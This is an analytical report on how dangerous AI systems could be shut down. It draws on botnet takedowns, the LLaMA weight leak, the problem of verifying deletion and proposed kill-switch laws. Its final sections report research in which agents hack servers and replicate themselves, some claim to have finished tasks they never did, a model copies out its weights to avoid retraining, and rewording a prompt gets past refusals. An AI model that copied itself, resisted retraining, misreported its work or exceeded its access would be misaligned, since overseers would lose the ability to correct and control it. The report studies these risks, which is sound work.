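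The three scholars agree more than their conclusions suggest. According to Fair Observer, Price also found that young groups are the most vulnerable and that groups that have lasted 20 years are much more likely to survive. The scholars disagree most clearly about religion. Price found religious groups almost five times as likely as nationalist ones to end after losing a leader, whereas Jordan found religious groups highly resistant. Their different time limits may explain part of the gap, since a religious group could survive two years and still die out within ten. Johnston found no clear difference between insurgencies based on ideology and those based on identity.

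None of these samples includes governments, and Price's argument gives a reason for caution in applying his results to them. He argues that decapitation works only if the leader matters to the organisation's success and is hard to replace. He thinks terrorist groups meet both conditions because they are violent, secret and held together by shared values, which makes a leader's authority personal and hard to pass on. A state has a constitution, salaried officials and usually a designated deputy. The Islamic Republic was 47 years old when Khamenei died, and Maduro's movement had governed Venezuela for almost 27 years. Going by Jordan's work, one would have expected both to survive.

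Removing a leader reliably ends his own role, but much less reliably the government or movement he led. Maduro no longer governs Venezuela and Khamenei no longer commands Iran's forces, but the organisations that carried out their orders now take orders from their successors. Guzmán's arrest did more damage to Shining Path because his followers had no court or assembly that could appoint a replacement they would all accept.

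## Computer worms and botnets that outlasted raids and arrests

Venezuela and Iran kept functioning without their leaders because other officials took over, but malicious software can keep running on other people's computers with nobody in charge. Police forces and security companies have been shutting down such software for about two decades, including some with around a million copies. Their work is the closest precedent for removing a dangerous AI system that has spread across many machines, which no state has yet had to do.

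A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and can control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Each infected computer, or bot, runs a copy of the same program. The criminals send orders and new software to the bots through a command channel. In the simplest design, the channel is a few servers that every bot contacts. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots pass orders to one another, so there is no central server for the police to seize.

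Defenders often break a command channel by redirecting the bots' messages to a server of their own, called a sinkhole. The computers stay infected, but the sinkhole sends them no criminal orders, and defenders can use it to count them.

### Conficker: a million copies that nobody controlled

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It appeared in November 2008 and used a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had just released a patch for the flaw, but a third of all machines still lacked it in January 2009, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), a study of what happened to the worm over the next six years.

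Each copy of Conficker checked 250 new internet addresses a day for orders. Defenders had to block all of them, because Conficker's creators needed to register only one. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group in early 2009 to do this. They mostly succeeded, but small errors on two occasions in March let the creators reach part of the botnet and update it. The new version generated 50,000 possible addresses a day and could also receive updates from other infected machines. In April the creators used it to sell fake antivirus software, which almost a million people bought.

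The worm's creators later abandoned the botnet. In 2011 the FBI and foreign police forces arrested several people linked to the fake antivirus business, which had taken in $72 million. Asghari and colleagues do not credit these arrests with the worm's decline, because the decline had started earlier and the creators had already lost control of most of the botnet.

To measure that decline, they used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 for 62 countries. The records list internet addresses rather than computers. A German household's address typically changed every day, while a Dutch one could stay the same for months, so a weekly count would have made Germany look far worse than it was. They therefore counted the average number of addresses seen in an hour. This misses computers that are switched off, but it gives a fair picture of how fast the number was falling. After the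 peak, the fall in each country closely followed an exponential curve:

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

Here H is the number of bots at the peak, t_P is the week of the peak, and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, a decline of 37 per cent a year, which halves the number of bots about every eighteen months. The decline was about 23 per cent a year in the slowest countries and more than 50 per cent in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the defenders had blocked the channel.

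Blocking the channel ended the authors' control over the infected machines, but the number of infections kept growing for a long time because the worm needed no orders to spread. In most countries the number peaked around the end of 2010, probably when the worm ran out of vulnerable computers.

Several governments and industry groups set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries. Only about half a dozen countries had such centres, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that others' computers were soon reinfected. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on.

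The surviving copies did little harm themselves, but the computers they ran on were open to other criminals. Late in 2014, about 284,000 internet addresses appeared in the records of both Conficker and GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole money. These made up 15 per cent of the GameOver Zeus addresses. Comparing the records day by day, which reduces the distortion from changing addresses, gives an overlap of 6 per cent. That is still large for two infections that each affected few internet users.

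### GameOver Zeus: the accused author stayed free

GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet, appeared around September 2011 and stole banking passwords, which its operators used to transfer money to accounts abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* puts its size at 500,000 to 1 million computers and the losses at more than $100 million. A senior FBI official called it the most sophisticated botnet that the bureau and its allies had ever tried to disrupt.

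In late May 2014 American officials, with court approval, began redirecting the infected computers to substitute servers whenever the computers requested orders. The court also let the FBI collect the computers' internet addresses so that others could help the owners remove the program. Officials could do all this without entering victims' homes or reading their files.

Police also seized the servers behind Cryptolocker, a program that GameOver Zeus helped to distribute. Cryptolocker encrypted people's files so that its operators could demand payment for the key, and it had infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014. After the seizure, copies could still infect new computers, but they could not encrypt files there without reaching the servers, so they no longer worked for extortion.

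Prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with helping to run GameOver Zeus and named him as a leader of the gang behind both programs. He was still free when they announced the charges (Kopytoff, 2014). The United States later offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest, but no country is known to have arrested him. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the operation could hardly have depended on catching him.

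About six weeks after the operation began, officials told the court that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server. The number of infected computers had fallen by just 31 per cent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. More than two thirds of the copies had survived, but the gang could not use them.

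Asghari and colleagues were less impressed than the Justice Department, which was reporting on its own success. They describe the struggle over GameOver Zeus as "more a tug of war" than a definitive takedown. In six weeks at the end of 2014, its sinkhole received messages from almost 1.9 million internet addresses. That figure overstates the number of infected computers, but it shows that many copies were still running half a year after the takedown. If the gang had regained the channel, those copies could have started stealing passwords again.

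A sinkhole, like a prison sentence, therefore has to be maintained for as long as the danger lasts, and a lapse can undo years of work. Asghari and colleagues recommend that clean-up programmes help pay for sinkholes over the long term, partly because internet providers need the sinkholes' records to find infected customers.

### Emotet: the copies went and the botnet came back

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details and became a service for other criminals. Its operators broke into computers by emailing infected attachments, then sold the access to gangs that stole data or demanded ransoms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes an infection that disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and caused more than $1.4 million in losses.

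Emotet's operators ran several hundred servers around the world, partly to survive attempts to shut them down. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of this infrastructure "from the inside", according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Ukrainian police raided an apartment, took computer equipment and arrested two people they did not name, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*.

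Police then used Emotet's own update system to disable it. On servers they controlled, they replaced the malware with their own file, which infected computers downloaded at the next routine update. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators but did not remove other malicious programs that Emotet had already installed, so other gangs could still use those programs to steal a company's data.

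On 25 April 2021, an uninstall command removed Emotet from roughly one million computers (SecurityWeek, *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*). The police had completed in three months a cleanup that the Conficker defenders had not managed in six years. They did not need the computer owners' cooperation, because Emotet accepted whatever its servers sent.

Emotet returned in November 2021. On the 15th, Brad Duncan, a security analyst who had seen no new activity since the remnants died out early in the year, found fresh infections (Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*). The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reported that the operators had set up new command servers and were relying on another gang, TrickBot, for their first foothold. Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022)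 found that the new botnet had reached about 130,000 computers in 179 countries by March 2022. It was growing but was probably still much smaller than before the takedown, when police had counted 1.6 million infected addresses over a longer period.

TrickBot had also survived a takedown in October 2020, when several companies disabled 94 per cent of its core servers. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 new victims over the next eleven months. An attack on a shared channel can fail if enough of the channel survives for the operators to rebuild it.

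Emotet and Conficker show that the number of surviving copies is a poor measure of the remaining danger. Almost a million copies of Conficker survived, but it never again became a serious threat in its own right. Emotet lost nearly all its copies but returned within ten months, because its operators still had the program, the skill to run it and a reason to do so. Their stored code served the same purpose as a backup of an AI model's weights.

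### Sality and current practice

Methods have improved since then, at least against peer-to-peer networks. The Sality botnet had been running since 2003 and at its peak gave its operator access to as many as a million computers. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had supported work against it since 2017. It was difficult to stop because it had no central point to shut down, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026).

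On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with the police, cut off the more than 15,000 computers still in the Sality botnet. Every copy of the program kept a list of other infected computers to contact. CrowdStrike replaced the entries with computers that the defenders controlled, according to Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026). American, Bulgarian, Hungarian and Romanian authorities also seized or blocked internet addresses that the botnet used. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group, is helping to identify the infected computers and warn their owners.

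CrowdStrike said the properties that made Sality resilient also "created the conditions for its undoing", CyberScoop reported. Because the copies relied on one another for contacts, they could survive the loss of any server, but this also made their contact lists a shared weakness.

CrowdStrike ran the operation and has an interest in calling it a success, and three months is too short a time to show that the result will last. Sality had also shrunk to a small fraction of its peak before the takedown. According to TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet*, its infections renewed themselves without the operator's help. Some copies may therefore keep spreading, as Conficker did, even though nobody can send them commands.

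Such operations are now fairly common. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices. In November American officials announced an international operation against another malicious program, Gootloader (U.S. Department of Justice, *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, 2026).

### What the copies had in common

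In each of these cases, defenders used something that all the copies depended on instead of finding the infected computers one at a time. For Conficker it was the daily list of addresses, for GameOver Zeus and Sality the way infected machines found one another, and for Emotet the servers that sent out updates. Because the copies ran the same program, a method that worked on one would usually work on the rest.

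Seizing one bot in a peer-to-peer network, or even a hundred, achieves almost nothing. But the network may still have a single point of failure in the rules its bots use to communicate. This is harder to find than a central server. Defenders may need years to understand it, as they did with Sality, and the cooperation of several governments and companies to use it.

Defenders can do less with a flaw in the victims' computers than with a command channel. One patch could close the Windows flaw that Conficker exploited, but only on computers that installed it. Asghari and colleagues found that, after allowing for differences in technological development, countries with high rates of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user at the peak as countries with low rates. They suggest that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates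 because they fear losing the use of their software. The researchers rank automatic updates among the strongest tools against botnets because they let one company repair millions of machines without asking each owner to act.

Breaking a channel also leaves its operators free to build another. Emotet's update servers were a single point of removal for the botnet that existed in January 2021, but not for the gang's ability to create a new one. Arresting more of the gang might have prevented the botnet's return, but deleting more copies from victims' computers would not have. Arrests and technical takedowns therefore complement each other when a small group holds the code. Both would help less if the code were public.

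### Copies that could make their own plans

Unlike a capable AI agent, the Conficker and Emotet botnets relied on people to do their planning. Those people adapted quickly. After defenders blocked 250 addresses a day, Conficker's creators released a version that generated 50,000, and Emotet's operators found another gang to help them start again. But the programs on the infected computers could only follow instructions that somebody had already written, so breaking the channel stopped new plans from reaching them. Asghari and colleagues write that bots in this position "basically remain waiting" for the attackers to reconnect.

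If an AI agent running on a captured machine lost contact with its operators or with other copies, it might continue its task, look for another way to communicate or try to move to a different computer, all without waiting for instructions. Defenders who cut off a group of such agents might face many copies trying different responses, some of them unexpected, whereas a botnet that has been cut off is usually still running the same program the next day. Conficker had no ability to plan, yet it kept spreading for almost two years after losing its channel. An agent that could plan and copy itself, as some have done in tests, could be considerably harder to contain.

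Other differences help the defenders. Conficker could run for years on an old home computer because it used little of the machine's power and the owner had no reason to look for it. A company that rents out the chips a large AI model needs would probably notice an unfamiliar program using dozens of them. This protection weakens as smaller models become more capable, since more machines can run them and fewer owners would notice.

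Breaking the links between AI agents could be worthwhile even if each one carried on alone, because they could no longer share what they had learned, divide up the work or warn one another. That would stop an attack that needed thousands of copies acting together, but not one that a single copy could carry out.

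## Leaked model weights and the problem of proving deletion

Police could remove Emotet from about a million computers because every copy received its updates from the same servers. A file of model weights receives no updates or commands, so once strangers have downloaded it, the owner can remove their copies only by finding each one or persuading its holder to delete it. Meta faced this problem in March 2023, when the weights of LLaMA, a language model it had meant to share only with researchers, appeared online.

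### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, it outperformed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on all 20 tasks in a set of tests. Researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could ask for the weights if they accepted a non-commercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta said it would approve requests case by case.

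A week later, a link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders also send pieces of the file to others, so no central server has to hold it.

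Users also posted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, where programmers share code and models. Meta responded with takedown requests. Vice quoted a notice in which Meta called one copy an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties" that infringed its copyright, and that copy went offline. The copyright claim was debatable because copyright protects human authorship and an automated process produces the weights, but the sites had little reason to contest it.

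Meta's takedown requests worked on companies it could identify and contact. They could do little about private BitTorrent users in many countries, most of whom Meta could not identify and any of whom could upload the file again. Breaking up the BitTorrent network would not have helped much either, because people who had finished downloading LLaMA no longer needed it. By contrast, defenders could cut off a peer-to-peer botnet such as GameOver Zeus because the infected computers needed the network to get orders.

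Some 4chan users soon claimed to be running the model on their own machines. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Meta's failure to recover LLaMA did the public little harm because the model was weak, but failing to recover a much more capable model could do far more.

### What has changed since 2023

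Meta soon stopped trying to restrict its models in this way. In July 2023 it published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, and let most businesses use them. Many developers now routinely publish their models' weights, so anyone can get them without a leak. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model described in the first section, has about 43 times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA. Parameter counts are a crude measure of ability, but current open-weight models can also write software and carry out long tasks as agents, which LLaMA could not do reliably.

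Leaks of unpublished models have continued too. In January 2024, an employee of one of the French developer Mistral's customers posted a compressed version of a Mistral model online. Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and suggested that the uploader credit the company, rather than demanding the file's removal.

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because somebody published the files. A government or criminal group that stole weights for its own use would keep quiet, and the owner might not notice the theft or might not tell its customers. The known leaks are therefore a poor guide to how many thefts there have been.

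### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

A developer that still controls its model can delete its own copies, but Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that it could not prove to another state that it had done so. He is concerned with models that could cause large-scale harm, automate enough AI research to produce a harmful successor, or be modified to do either.

Suppose a government orders a company to delete such a model and the company obeys. A rival government wants proof before it deletes its own. Training leaves many copies and checkpoints, so collecting the original would not be enough. Inspectors would have to account for every place the weights have ever been.

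The weights are also easy to move. Barnett says the largest open models are around one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Kimi K3 would take about three and a half hours. A developer can limit how much data leaves its buildings, but Barnett cites a 2026 paper on how thieves could heavily compress weights to get them out.

Tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would help, but they might miss an attack on the hardware. In a side-channel attack, for example, someone works out what a chip is processing from physical traces such as its power use or electromagnetic emissions. Barnett thinks weights could leak this way, to a spy or to the developer itself. Inspectors who arrived after training couldn't rule out that someone had already taken a copy. Whoever had it would need only a small cluster of chips to run it.

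An inspector can prove that a copy of a model exists by finding one, but to prove that none exists, he would have to search every drive on which somebody might have saved it. Peru could show reporters that it had Guzmán in custody, whereas a developer that has deleted a model has nothing comparable to show. This may discourage deletion, because a government that expects its rivals to assume it has kept a copy would give up the model and gain little trust.

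Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites, as evidence that hostile powers can agree to intrusive checks. But those inspectors counted missiles and launchers, which are large and slow to build. The treaties suggest that a state might let inspectors in, but are much weaker evidence that inspectors could find a file.

Barnett therefore wants governments to monitor how chips are used. He thinks that if a dangerous model exists, they should at a minimum monitor what its developer runs and keep checking that the weights do not leave the developer. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or confirm that chips run only approved models. They would have to cover even small clusters, which might be prohibitively difficult, and Barnett concludes that it would be far cheaper never to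 train such a model.

He is right that deletion cannot be proved at present, but his standard is demanding because he asks what rival states would need to trust each other. Regulators often settle for less. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures and to confirm in writing that it had done so. That was probably enough for a small company with little reason to hide a copy. A company ordered to destroy its most valuable product would have a much stronger reason to hide one, as would a government that saw the model as a weapon.

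### When only a few people hold the copies

Barnett says authorities might be able to stop the spread if the weights have reached only a limited group rather than thousands of downloaders. But he says it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group had made further copies.

Whether this works depends partly on how many holders there are and how far the authorities can trust them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of n holders has the same chance p of secretly keeping or passing on a copy after receiving an order to delete it, and that they decide independently. The chance that no copy survives is then

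(1 − p)ⁿ

If each holder has a 5 per cent chance of keeping a copy, the chance that every copy is gone is 77 per cent with five holders and less than 1 per cent with a hundred. If each holder's chance is only 1 per cent, the figures are 95 per cent and 37 per cent. Keeping the group small therefore makes complete deletion much more likely, although real holders would not decide independently, since colleagues might agree to hide a copy together.

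The authorities also have to know who the holders are, reach them before they make more copies and have some power over them. Meta had many of these advantages in LLaMA's first week, since it had approved the recipients and they had accepted a licence, but the weights still got out. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, n might be one, but p would be close to 100 per cent. The service would at least have a reason to keep the weights from everyone else, which would limit their spread but would not make its own copy any safer.

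### What SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act cover

A law can avoid some of these difficulties by requiring a developer to stop running a model instead of erasing it. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, took this approach. It would mainly have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

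Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer". The drafters counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, but left out copies on a thief's or stranger's computer. If they had included those, hardly anyone could have lawfully published a covered model's weights, because a publisher can't switch off copies it has given away.

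To address the risk of escaped copies, SB 1047 would have required developers to protect model weights against theft and to report any theft, accidental release or "escape" to California's attorney general within 72 hours of learning about it.

Another provision might have helped to shut down some stolen copies. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train or run models. But this would have applied only when the customer used enough computing to train a covered model. Somebody who rented 16 chips to run a stolen model would probably have fallen far below that level.

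The bill would not have given any official direct power to order a shutdown. Each developer would have had to describe the conditions under which it would carry one out. The attorney general could have sued over violations and asked a court for an injunction. SB 53, the narrower law California passed in 2025, has no shutdown requirement.

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority more of the initiative. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. According to separate Commission guidance, the rules apply to providers anywhere in the world that place a model on the EU market, even free of charge. The Commission's AI Office may first hold talks with the provider, and if the provider promises to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. Article 93 uses the word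 "request", but a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act borrows the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from product safety law and defines them for AI systems, not for models as such. Withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting it back from its users or having it disabled. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do much the same by cutting off its European customers. A company that has published the weights can close its download page, but it can only ask people who already have the file to stop using it. Article 93 also does not require deletion, and a model withdrawn in Europe could still be used elsewhere.

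The two texts therefore lead to nearly the same result for copies outside the developer's control. SB 1047 excluded these copies from the shutdown duty, and the Commission can request a recall that the provider may be unable to carry out.

### Newer proposals to switch off models and data centres

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The same week, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. The bill would require some companies to maintain the ability to shut down a model and cut off its users. It would apply to companies that run a model developed with more than $100 million of computing, offer it to others as an online service or something similar, and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

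The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown or a milder restriction after a "covered incident". Examples include interference with an instruction to shut down, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people, and a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, would shut the system down. Officials would check that the company had complied, and defying the order could cost it $20 million a day. Incidents during structured testing generally do not count, so the secretary might not have been able to issue an order after the break-in at Hugging Face.

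A company under such an order would have to preserve the weights, because investigators would need them as evidence and the company could restart the model if the order turned out to be a mistake. This makes the measure more like imprisonment than execution, because somebody has to keep guarding the file and a later official could allow its release.

The bill would do little about copies held by anyone other than the developer. Someone who stole a model would be unlikely to earn the $500 million a year that would bring them under the bill, as would most people who downloaded an open one. The secretary could change the definition of who is covered, and would have to consider how developers make their weights available, but an order would still work only if it reached someone able to obey it.

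Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough against a cyberattack. He also told Reason that companies might meet the official minimum and stop competing on safety (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). His point about speed is a good one, since the secretary would have to establish that an incident had occurred and consult two other officials, while a thief could copy a terabyte in an afternoon. But companies would have to build the shutdown capability in advance, and they could use it without waiting for an order. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, consider it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when. The Lieu–Moran bill is clearer about who would use the switch than about what it would turn off, at least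 for a model that also runs outside its developer's servers.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers an emergency power to shut down data centres as well as AI systems. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and practise using it. Eleven MPs supported the proposal in the spring of 2026, but the government had not endorsed it. A minister could stop a stolen copy as easily as a licensed one, because the power would apply to the data centre regardless of whose model was running there. It would not cover a copy abroad, and it might miss one on a few servers in an office.

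*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar announced on 23 September 2026, goes furthest. It would prohibit AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any that existed. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies might have to surrender their technology to the government, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

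Sanders said he had modelled the penalties on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But seizing a bomb's plutonium disables the bomb, while a company that hands over a drive of model weights may have kept another copy. The agency could destroy every copy it received and still need informers, inspections and the threat of prison to find any others.

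## AI agents that copied themselves in tests or acted outside them

LLaMA spread because people downloaded it, but an AI agent that could replicate itself could spread without their help. Researchers have tested for this ability in controlled settings. In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, although nobody had told them to.

### Testing the parts separately

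*RepliBench* (2025), a benchmark from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides replication into four abilities. An agent would have to obtain the money or computing power to run copies, extract its weights from the developer's guarded machines, start a copy on a new machine, and keep it running without people regaining control. The benchmark has 20 groups of tasks, such as opening a cloud computing account or building a command system for a network of machines. The institute ran the tasks in a closed environment and, where it could, simulated outside services such as payment processors.

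None of the seven models it tested could do every task. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of them in their hardest versions. This standard is generous, because an agent that succeeds in only 7 per cent of independent tries would meet it. Allowing ten tries is reasonable in a test meant to give early warning, but an agent that fails to get past a developer's defences might not get a second try.

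The models were good at dealing with cloud providers and using cryptocurrency. They failed an identity check that required a selfie and a matching identity card, and they struggled to extract weights protected by realistic defences or to set up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that the models did not pose an immediate threat of autonomous replication, but warned that this could change quickly.

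When the parts are tested separately, a model that cannot do one necessary part probably cannot do the whole. Passing every test is weaker evidence of danger, because a model might still fail to put the parts together. But some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not attempted, and others skipped steps that seemed unethical, so their scores may understate what they could do.

### Palisade's test of the whole sequence

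In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested all the steps together, except paying for computing and surviving for long. Palisade also ran the shutdown tests described in the first section. The researchers instructed an agent to break into a particular server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start it. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

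Agents running on Qwen, a family of open-weight models, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents had no access to theirs, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The success rates below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model running the agent | Weights installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
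| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The samples are small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 47 per cent. If refusals count as failures, its rate falls to 27 per cent and GPT-5.4's to 15 per cent. But this kind of error can't plausibly explain the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months apart.

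That improvement came almost entirely in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the weights in only eight and got a working model in two. Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 32 runs and got a working model in six. Many of these agents failed to load the weights they had copied. Opus 4.6 was much better at this ordinary technical work. The test servers had almost no defences, so the rise from 6 to 81 per cent is weak evidence of whether newer models are better at getting past real ones.

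The 81 per cent success rate was also for Opus 4.6 copying another model, Qwen3.5-122B. Every later copy in a chain started this way would have been made by Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded much less often.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second machine, installed itself there and passed on the instruction, and the new copy did the same to the third machine. After 2 hours and 41 minutes there were three new copies, made without human intervention. The researchers then stopped the experiment, though the last copy was working and could have gone on.

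One such chain shows that this is possible but not that it would be common. If each step succeeded 33 per cent of the time, as in the main experiment, and the steps were independent, about one attempt in 27 would produce three copies in a row.

### What a spreading population would need

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one other before somebody stops it. Suppose that a copy can try k suitable machines in that time and succeeds on each with probability p. For the population to grow,

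k × p > 1

With Qwen3.6-27B's p of 33 per cent, a copy would need to try just over three machines. If better defences reduced p to 1 per cent, it would need to try more than 100.

Air and colleagues' experiment shows that p can be high under easy conditions. Each target had one deliberate weakness and no web application firewall or intrusion detection system. Real servers vary widely, and nobody has measured p for a representative sample.

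Time is probably not the main limit on k. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that companies typically take ten days to notice an intrusion. That would allow at least 240 attempts of up to an hour each. But failed attempts can also raise an alarm, and large file transfers and unusual chip use may expose an agent.

Suitable machines are harder to find. Qwen3.5-122B needed two H100 chips and room for about 119 gigabytes of weights, while Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100. Only a small share of servers on the internet have such chips. In the experiment, the agents received the address of a machine that had them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with enough GPUs. They expect this obstacle to shrink as capable models get smaller and more organisations install GPUs.

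An agent could also rent machines instead of breaking into them. Air and colleagues put the price of one A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year to run a single copy continuously. The experiment did not require agents to earn this money or to keep a copy running for weeks while the machine's owner tried to remove it.

It also left out the theft of a frontier model's own weights. Qwen's weights are public and were already on the machine where the agent started. In some runs the agent chose, unprompted, to download them from Hugging Face instead of copying them across. An agent running on Claude or GPT would first have to get into its developer's closely guarded storage, and would then need far more chips than one A100.

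### Ability and inclination

Palisade's agents copied themselves because Air and colleagues told them to. The evidence is mixed on whether a model would do so without instructions. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although the models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

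Researchers have produced such attempts by giving models a strong reason to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials. The researchers had trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 per cent. In another study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they controlled a computing cluster and came under operational pressure. These results suggest that models can copy themselves as a means to another end, but the researchers had arranged situations in which copying was a good means.

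A person can release a self-replicating agent even if the model has no inclination to copy itself. Many of the refusals in Palisade's experiment depended on the prompt's wording. Qwen models often refused because they took the task to be unauthorised access, but some went ahead when the prompt described it as a competition or a safety test. Anyone who has the weights of an open model can also train the refusals away. Police could still arrest the person who released the agent, but that wouldn't stop the copies, just as the arrests in the Conficker case didn't stop the worm.

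METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, considered the case with no such person in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). According to Air and colleagues, METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

Air and colleagues conclude that once an agent starts replicating outside the infrastructure where it began, there is "no single off switch". This holds for the copies in their experiment, which each carried their own weights and didn't depend on one another. It is less certain that such a population would form. Air and colleagues note that a rogue frontier model would have to steal or recreate its weights and might need specialised hardware, though they add that it could instead train a smaller model to imitate it or use another model. Either substitute would usually be less capable, and so easier to contain.

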